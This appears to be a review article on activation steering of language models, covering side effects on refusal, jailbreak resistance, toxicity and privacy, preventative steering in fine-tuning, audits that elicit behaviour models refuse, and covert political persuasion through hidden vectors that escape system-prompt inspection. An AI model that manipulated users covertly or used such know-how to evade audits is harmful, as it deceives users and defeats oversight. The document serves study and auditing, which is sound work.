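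Training is better suited than steering to a developer who wants equal treatment for every user. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for similar framing and equally helpful answers across paired political prompts. This substantially reduced bias, including on benchmarks the model had not trained on, and preserved overall helpfulness. A fixed steering vector cannot balance a pair this way, because it pushes essays for and against a policy in the same direction.

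Steering is preferable when an open model's free text leans the same way across many topics, even with a good prompt, and the operator wants a correction that is adjustable and easy to remove. If the task is only to choose between fixed answers, adjusting the answer probabilities directly is simpler and doesn't change the activations. Before using a vector, the operator should check that it moves slanted answers towards the chosen target without shifting balanced ones, and that it doesn't reduce the measured lean by making the model vaguer.

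## Checking for side effects

A steering vector that shifts its target trait can also change answers unrelated to that trait. Researchers have found that steering one Big Five trait can shift the others, and that steering can change how often a model agrees with stereotypes, writes abusive text, reveals private details and refuses harmful requests. They usually check a steered model with a knowledge test, which can't detect most of these changes.

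### Why other behaviour changes

A mean-difference vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts used to compute it. Agreeable texts are kinder than disagreeable ones, but they probably also agree with people more often. Suppose activations hold only two numbers. The first makes the wording warmer, and the second is the log odds that the model agrees with a statement. The agreeableness vector is (1, 0.5). When the model reads a certain stereotype, the second number is −2, so the model agrees with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. Steering with α = 3 adds three times the vector, which raises the second number to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. If the model's answers to multiple-choice chemistry questions depend on neither number, its knowledge score stays the same.

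A test score can also change because the scoring fails. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a strongly steered model may add an explanation when the question requires only "yes" or "no", and an automatic scoring script may then misread a valid answer. Judge models are also less reliable on very emotional text. The paper's example is a reply from a model steered towards joy, which was asked whether people from Berlin commit more crimes. The researchers argue that the judge was wrong to fail the reply because it recognises the misconception. But the reply also states that Berlin certainly had a surge in crime in the early 1990s, so the judge had some reason to fail it, and a person needs to check cases like this.

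The table lists the main kinds of test and one way in which each can mislead.

| Behaviour | Typical test | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | multiple-choice exam questions | it doesn't cover what the model writes freely |
| Instruction following | requests with a rule a program can check, such as a word limit | a reply can obey the rule and still be wrong |
| Truthfulness | questions that contain a false claim | the judge may overlook a correction in emotional text |
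| Toxicity | abusiveness of replies to jailbreak prompts | it leaves out how often the model complies |
| Stereotyping | whether the model agrees with a stereotype | a habit of agreeing with everything looks the same |
| Privacy | a stranger's request for someone's password | a model that refuses everyone gets a perfect score |
| Refusal | harmful requests | a model that also refuses harmless ones looks safer |

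### What PsySET found for each method

Banayeeanzade and colleagues included such tests in PsySET, their comparison of steering methods. They used TrustLLM, an existing benchmark for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B after steering the model with prompts, vectors or supervised fine-tuning. These are the personality effects they highlight:

| Trait steered | Method | Side effect |
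|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, upward | vector | agrees with stereotypes more |
| Conscientiousness | vector | writes less toxic text |
| Neuroticism | fine-tuning | resists jailbreaks less well |
| Openness | prompt | recognises private information better |
| Extraversion | prompt | copes better with unfamiliar kinds of input |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the agreeableness effect as specific to the method, so prompting for an agreeable persona may not produce it. A general readiness to agree, as in the toy example, would explain the effect. Asking the model about the opposite of each stereotype as well would test this explanation. If the model agreed more with both, the vector would have made it readier to agree in general without making it more prejudiced.

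TrustLLM measures toxicity in replies to jailbreak prompts, because models usually refuse to write toxic text. Steering towards conscientiousness made those replies less abusive, but this doesn't show that the model complied with fewer of the prompts. In the team's emotion experiments, a joyful model was much easier to jailbreak than an unsteered one but less likely to use toxic language. In one example from the appendix, an angry model's reply had a toxicity score of 0.91, compared with 0.39 for the joyful model and 0.41 for the unsteered one.

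The emotion results also help show whether a side effect comes from the method or from the state it produces. Joy weakened resistance to jailbreaks whether the team induced it with a vector or a prompt, so the vector itself is probably not the cause. Both methods also worsened the model's choices in moral dilemmas. Each personality effect in the table comes from a single method, so its cause is harder to identify.

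Some apparent improvements come from unwanted changes in behavior. Steering a model toward anger made it better at protecting private information, possibly because it gave shorter replies and refused more often. When a stranger asked for a woman's phone password, the unsteered model and the one steered toward joy both revealed it, while the one steered toward anger refused and swore at the stranger. A fair test would also include requests from people who are entitled to the information.

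A model can pass the main part of a test and still make factual errors. When a question credited Google to the founders of Apple, the angry model corrected the mistake but then named one of Google's founders as "Larry Mullen". Politically steered models have also invented quotations. A test that checks only whether the model rejects the false claim would miss these errors.

The highlighted effects are best treated as leads to follow up. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe TrustLLM as having 22 subtasks. Testing five traits in two directions with three methods on every subtask would give 660 comparisons, and about 33 of these would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone. The highlighted effects also come from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

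### Reasoning and instruction following

Personality steering can also affect how well a model performs tasks. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered each Big Five trait in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They boosted and suppressed individual neurons rather than adding a vector to the residual stream, so their results are only indirect evidence about activation addition.

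All ten steering conditions improved instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points on average across the models, but worsened reasoning on BBH, a set of difficult multi-step problems. Steering toward low extraversion lowered BBH scores the most, by an average of 39.5 points, from 62% to about 22%. Effects on expert knowledge varied more from model to model.

High and low levels of every trait moved these scores in the same direction, which is suspicious. If extraversion itself affected reasoning, one would expect raising and lowering it to have opposite effects. Much of the change may come from disturbing the neurons at all, which a control that disturbs random neurons could test. The absolute difference between the high and low conditions is a better measure of the trait's own effect. It averaged about 12 points for openness and extraversion and 4 for neuroticism.

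Chen and colleagues also checked whether these differences matched findings about people, such as anxiety impairing performance. The differences matched in 14 of 19 comparisons. Random guessing with even odds would produce at least that many matches about 3% of the time, but the comparisons share models and questions, so the evidence is weaker than this suggests. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and arithmetic were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while those on instruction following persisted.

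Steering a single internal feature has also had mixed effects. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), steering an openness feature improved performance on generative and abstract reasoning tasks, especially in creative skill. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering an agreeableness feature improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

### An audit of steering during training

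A vector can also cause side effects that last after it is removed. In preventative steering, which *Persona Vectors* introduced, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the shift towards the trait that training would otherwise build into the weights.

Suppose a model starts at 2 along a sycophancy direction, and fitting the training texts requires a position of 10. Ordinary training would change the weights to add the missing 8. If the vector adds all 8 during training, the weights don't need to change in this respect, and the model returns to 2 when the vector is removed. If the vector adds only 3, training changes the weights to add the other 5, and the model ends up at 7 without the vector.

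Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, two of the researchers who developed preventative steering, recommended it because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also preserved refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), with steering strengths from 0 to 3. At strength 0, the model learns from the same data without a vector, so comparing it with the other strengths isolates the vector's effect.

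The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, at strengths 0 and 3. The last column gives the range of MMLU scores over all strengths and both kinds of data.

| Model | Hallucination data | Sycophancy data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% | 69.6–70.3% |
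| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% | 74.7–76.2% |

MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any one series of strengths. Over the same range, the hallucination vector cut harmful compliance by 39 to 85 points, while the sycophancy vector changed it by no more than about 6. With the hallucination vector, the models learned to make things up almost as thoroughly as without it, but they refused far more harmful requests. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was above 96% in every model. In Llama, that score was still 94.6% at strength 3.

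The safety benchmarks gave conflicting results, so relying on only one could be misleading. For Qwen2.5 14B trained on sycophancy data, HarmBench showed no change between strengths 0 and 3, while StrongREJECT showed a small improvement (from 67% to 61%). On XSTest's unsafe prompts, compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

The large drops don't establish that preventative steering makes a model safer than it was originally, because Tang and colleagues don't report refusal in the original models. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal badly, and the vector may mainly have undone this damage. The paper also reports results for only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect needless refusals, so part of the apparent gain could come from refusing harmless requests too.

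Each result comes from a single training run, with no random vector for comparison, and none of the traits are from the Big Five. But the audit does show that refusal can change a great deal while the MMLU score stays stable.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Non Grata* that a persona that is safe when prompted can be unsafe when steered, depending on the model.

### What an unchanged knowledge score can hide

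MMLU tests whether a model can choose the correct answer to an exam question from four options. To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise the harm and write a refusal instead of an answer. A model can lose the ability to refuse without forgetting any chemistry or law, so there is little reason to expect its MMLU and refusal scores to change together.

The total score can also stay the same when individual knowledge answers change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after steering it gets 60 of those wrong and 60 of the others right. It still scores 70%, although at least 12% of its answers have changed. Counting the answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right reveals this without extra runs.

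A test that is too hard for the model is even less informative. GPQA consists of expert science questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the unsteered Qwen2.5 7B scored 27.7%, and the version with half a billion parameters scored 30.1%. Steering could hardly lower scores this close to chance, however much knowledge it disrupted.

### Whether mood and personality affect politics

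Steering a model with emotion vectors can change its answers on policy. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) tested steered models on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares users' answers on policy statements with those of the parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotion vectors moved individual answers to the left and negative ones moved them to the right. However, the ranking of the parties by agreement with the model stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

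Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that emotion affects concrete policy answers but not partisan identity. However, the ranking of parties by shared answers may be a less sensitive measure. Suppose the model shares 26 answers with one party and 20 with the next. If two answers switch from the first party's position to the second's, the counts become 24 and 22, but the ranking stays the same. The number of shared answers for each party would show the change.

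As on the Political Compass Test, the shift to the left could also occur because the model agrees more readily, if left-wing parties support more of the statements than right-wing parties do.

Steering hardly changed the other two models' answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to 89% of the statements however it was steered, and Gemma 2 9B to 95%. The evidence for an emotional effect on political answers therefore comes from one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model.

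The experiment also included a vector for moral reasoning, which contrasts following rules with weighing consequences. It changed Mistral's answers to moral scenarios as intended but didn't change its results on either political test. This suggests that the emotional effect isn't just a disturbance that any working vector would cause.

Steering a model's personality may well shift its political answers too. According to research cited in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), people high in openness and agreeableness more often describe themselves as progressive. Models learn from text written by people, so an openness vector could easily include some progressive politics. But no published study appears to have steered openness or agreeableness with a vector and then measured the model's political answers.

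The closest evidence comes from prompting rather than activation addition. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, giving models different personas changed their answers on the Political Compass Test, and larger models covered a wider range of positions. The shifts were associated with features of the persona descriptions, including occupations and interests. However, the personas did not represent different levels of a Big Five trait.

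The prompts and tests also mix personality with politics. The openness prompt in P², which Blas and colleagues used as their baseline, includes "views are liberal" in its description of the model, and the opposite prompt describes conservative views. Any political shift after these prompts is therefore partly a result of direct instruction. The IPIP-NEO likewise counts a tendency to vote for liberal candidates towards openness, and *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores "Openness to Difference" as left-leaning. A correlation between openness and politics on such tests could arise because their content overlaps.

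A proper test would build the openness vector from statements about art, ideas and new experiences, after removing any about voting, religion or social policy. It would then apply the tests and controls used for political vectors. The cosine between the openness vector and a political direction at the same layer could suggest a side effect in advance, but only the steered model's answers could show whether its political leaning had shifted.

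### A short audit

Anyone about to use a steered model can check it in the following order:

1. Read a sample of the contrast pairs and list what else differs between the two sides, such as length, flattery or political content. These differences suggest which side effects to look for.
2. Prepare the unsteered model, the steered model at the intended strength, the model with the vector reversed, and the model with a random vector of the same length. Add a prompted version with a similar level of the trait. For steering during training, include the original model and one fine-tuned on the same data without a vector.
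3. Test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Report each change from the baseline within the same run, as Handa, Wu and colleagues, in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, do, and count the answers that changed in each direction.
4. Test truthfulness, toxicity, stereotyping and privacy. Include reversed stereotypes and legitimate requests for information, so that agreeing with everything or refusing everyone doesn't look like a real change.
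5. Test refusal on at least two benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that sound harmful. Do this on the steered model itself, even if a prompted version has already passed.
6. Ask political questions, particularly after steering emotion, openness or agreeableness. Report the share of statements the model agrees with as well as its position.
7. Have people read a sample of answers without knowing which version wrote them, especially where the scores changed most or the benchmarks disagree.
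8. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the vector, the layer or the strength.

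## Uses of trait steering and its potential for manipulation

Researchers have proposed trait steering for tutors, companions and game characters, for simulating survey respondents, for auditing models and for keeping a model's character stable. Most of these uses have had only small or indirect tests, although thousands of people have talked to steered companions. Political steering could also influence people without their knowledge, but the evidence on persuasion comes almost entirely from models slanted by a prompt or training.

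### Companions, tutors and game characters

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained a vector that changes how strongly Llama 3.1 70B tries to form a relationship with the user. A positive α makes the model joke, claim feelings and show personal interest in the user, while a negative α makes it cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were each assigned one of five steering strengths from −1 to 1 and talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

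In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health didn't improve. Engagement and attachment both peaked at α = 0.5, not at the strongest steering.

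Kirk and colleagues chose steering over prompting partly for finer control. Each unit of α raised the model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. Prompts describing matching levels in words raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The steeper slope shows that the vector covers a wider range, but not that it can be set more precisely, and the comparison is between different models. A clearer advantage of steering is that α can take any value, which let them locate the peak.

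Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that AI tutors could express joy at a correct answer, or frustration to signal that a misunderstood concept needs another look. A prompt can already ask for both. The audit by Zeng and colleagues included eight traits of a primary school teacher, and the caring ones were mostly strong without steering. More expressive traits, such as creativity, had more room to increase. A steering vector might therefore make a tutor livelier, but the audit involved no pupils, so it can't show whether they would learn more.

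Game characters need knowledge as well as a manner. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. Coherence fell to 49, versus about 88 with prompting. A character's history and goals therefore belong in the prompt, and a vector could at most adjust its mood. The closest test of this is the *PERSONA* experiment on a character's changing mood, but it lacked a fair prompted baseline.

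### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers usually give simulated respondents their traits through a prompt. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models ten characteristics of each of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, such as age, region and income, and asked how each person had voted in 2021. The combined answers were close to the official result. The models' training data extends past that election, so their answers may partly reflect memorized results. The team ran separate prompts to gauge this prior knowledge.

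A description can set ten linked characteristics at once, which a single vector can't do. But Neruda and colleagues cite research in which simulated respondents matched a population's average answers but differed too little from one another. Steering might restore some of that variety if a researcher gave each respondent a different α, although this wouldn't make the differences realistic.

The closest tested application is Zhu and colleagues' method, which imitated 300 real people's questionnaire answers better than a prompt with example answers did. Steering a model toward a political party is less promising when the prompt also assigns it a party, because the assigned role can determine the answer regardless of steering strength.

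### Auditing a model

In an audit, steering can bring out behaviour that a model refuses to show when prompted. The "evil" vector taken from a fine-tuned model did this in gpt-oss-20b, and Zeng and colleagues found the remaining refusals in the model's written reasoning.

They also compared their results with the judgment of a psychologist who hadn't seen them. Of 17 traits a therapist might show, the psychologist judged seven desirable and ten undesirable. The six traits that both models showed strongly by default were all among the desirable ones. Undesirable traits, such as reassuring a patient too early, appeared mainly under steering. This suggests that training had given the models sensible defaults without removing their ability to behave otherwise.

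An audit that uses steering can't show how often users will see a behaviour. A strong steering vector may push activations to values that no ordinary conversation produces, so a high score under steering is a reason to test further with realistic prompts.

### Keeping a character stable

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether users could persuade a model to drop its assigned manner. Partway through a conversation, simulated users asked it to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. At strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points out of 10, while prompted models' scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The unsteered Llama also changed its behavior when asked, so the stability came from the steering vector.

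These strengths fall outside the range of −1 to 1 used in the main trial, which excluded them because they did more damage to the model's other abilities. Weaker steering may be easier to override. Stability also has a drawback for users, because someone who finds a steered companion too clingy may be unable to make it stop by asking.

### Who can steer and who can detect it

Anyone who runs a model can steer it, including developers of closed models and any company or campaign that can rent a server suitable for an open one. The steering vector does not appear in the system prompt, so users cannot detect it by reading the full prompt. Because the vector is a list of numbers, someone who obtained it would still have to test it to learn what it does.

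The effect of steering must still appear in the model's answers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was easy to notice. A slight preference for one side's arguments is much harder to spot in a single conversation. An outsider could find it by sending the same prompts many times and comparing the answers with earlier ones or, for an open model, with those of an unmodified copy. A difference would show that the operator had changed something, but not whether they had used a prompt, training or steering.

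### Whether slanted models change people's views

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the larger experiments, studied models that had not been instructed to persuade. Of the 935 registered US voters recruited, 695 discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. All three models favoured Biden in conversation. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among these voters had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

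That figure overstates the change. Potter and colleagues counted anyone who leaned slightly towards a candidate as voting for that candidate, so a neutral person who moved from 50% to 51% Biden became a Biden voter. The average leaning towards Biden rose only from 50.8% to 52.4%. Compared with a control group that wrote down their political thoughts instead, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

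Aldahoul and colleagues found no such effect when models discussed policy naturally. Their 1,523 US participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. Models given no side to argue moved opinions by −0.2 points, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the team had defined in advance as meaningful. Models given a system prompt to argue one side moved opinions by 10.6 points more.

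The two results may be compatible. In the natural chats, only 50% of conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in earlier tests, compared with 60% when the prompt assigned a side. These models' leanings may have barely shown in conversation, whereas the models in Potter and colleagues' study clearly favoured Biden. A model's replies to the user therefore matter more than its score on a political test.

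The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a model persuasive by having 76,977 UK adults talk to 19 models about 707 issues. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points when simply told to be persuasive, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. The team also built a reward model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

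More persuasive models made more checkable claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Adapting the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than one point.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In those experiments, people had agreed to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, they used a hidden system prompt to make one group's assistant argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

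| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Rated as trying to persuade (standard deviations above comparison group) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rated as biased (standard deviations above comparison group) | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Median words about basic income per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

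The one-point shift in the vote was not statistically significant. The effects were small partly because 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after the team added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. But even among people who received the argument because of the hidden prompt, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

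Users were also slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, which gives a company a commercial reason not to try this. However, the instruction was deliberately restrained and covered only one issue, so the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what a determined operator could do.

### From prompts to steering vectors

None of these experiments used activation addition to slant a conversation politically. Potter and colleagues used a related technique to make two Llama models less left-leaning, but their participants never talked to the altered versions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, half of the participants debated UK policy with a steered model, but the vector controlled the model's warmth, not its politics.

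A steered model should persuade as well as a prompted one if both write the same text, because people respond to the text. It is uncertain whether they would write the same text. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that persuasion depends heavily on the amount of information, and a political vector may change the wording or stance without adding any. Strong steering also makes answers less relevant and coherent. However, politically steered models have invented quotations, which readers could mistake for evidence, and users may find a vector harder to override than a prompt.

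A general political vector could also affect every reply, including advice about work or money. This would create more chances to influence users than an instruction about one policy, but it would also give outside testers more replies in which to find the slant. On present evidence, a hidden vector in a general-purpose assistant would probably change most users' views very little, though even a small average shift could matter in a close election. The risk is greater in a service for discussing politics, where sustained arguments are normal.

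### Disclosure

Labeling a chatbot as an AI does little to reduce how much it persuades people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. It moved views by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's persuasive purpose and actual instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

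A general warning can make people less easily persuaded by a model. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 US participants that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in views by 48% without significantly lowering trust in AI overall. Also revealing which side the model would argue brought no clear further benefit. A school or a newspaper could therefore give such a warning without knowing how an operator has steered a model. But participants read the warning just before a single conversation, and its effect may fade with repetition.

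A steering vector is harder for an operator to disclose than a prompt, because it contains no instructions to quote. The operator would have to describe the vector's purpose and show how it changes typical answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such statements can mislead, and argue that they should be binding and open to audit.

### Strength limits, logs and outside tests

Limiting the steering strength α would prevent the most damaged text but not necessarily the most influential text. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, attachment was greatest at a strength of 0.5, half the maximum tested. A fixed limit on α would also be of little use across models, because the same value can produce very different shifts. It would be more useful to limit a measured behaviour, such as the difference in helpfulness between left-wing and right-wing requests.

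To let an investigator reproduce what users received, a steering log would need to record the exact model and vector, the layers and tokens, the strength, any rule that switches steering on for certain users or topics, and the time of every change. An operator who wants to hide steering could leave it out of the log, so logs need outside checks.

Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits to detect changes in a chatbot's answers to the same prompts. Auditors should use ordinary accounts and varied user profiles, because an operator could switch the steering vector off for a known tester or apply it only to selected users. Paired political prompts and free-text questions would suit these audits better than a multiple-choice test.

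### US and EU rules

Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers of these models must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Guidance issued that December told agencies to write the principles into contracts.

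A vendor that secretly added a political vector to a model sold to an agency would appear to break this rule, since its wording doesn't depend on the technique used. The rule's weak point is enforcement, because the order lets vendors show compliance through documents such as the system prompt, specifications and evaluations, and the system prompt would not reveal a vector. The order doesn't regulate chatbots that companies offer to the public.

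The EU's AI Act covers private services too. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make informed decisions, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again with conditions about distorted behaviour and harm. Activation addition could fall under either ban, but a political slant alone would not be enough. An effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured would be hard to fit under Article 5. An AI companion steered to make vulnerable people dependent on it seems a more plausible case.

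Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. It does not require a chatbot to reveal a persuasive purpose, and the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not reveal one either. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not apply to chatbots. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors and, when personal data is used for targeting, to explain how recipients were selected.
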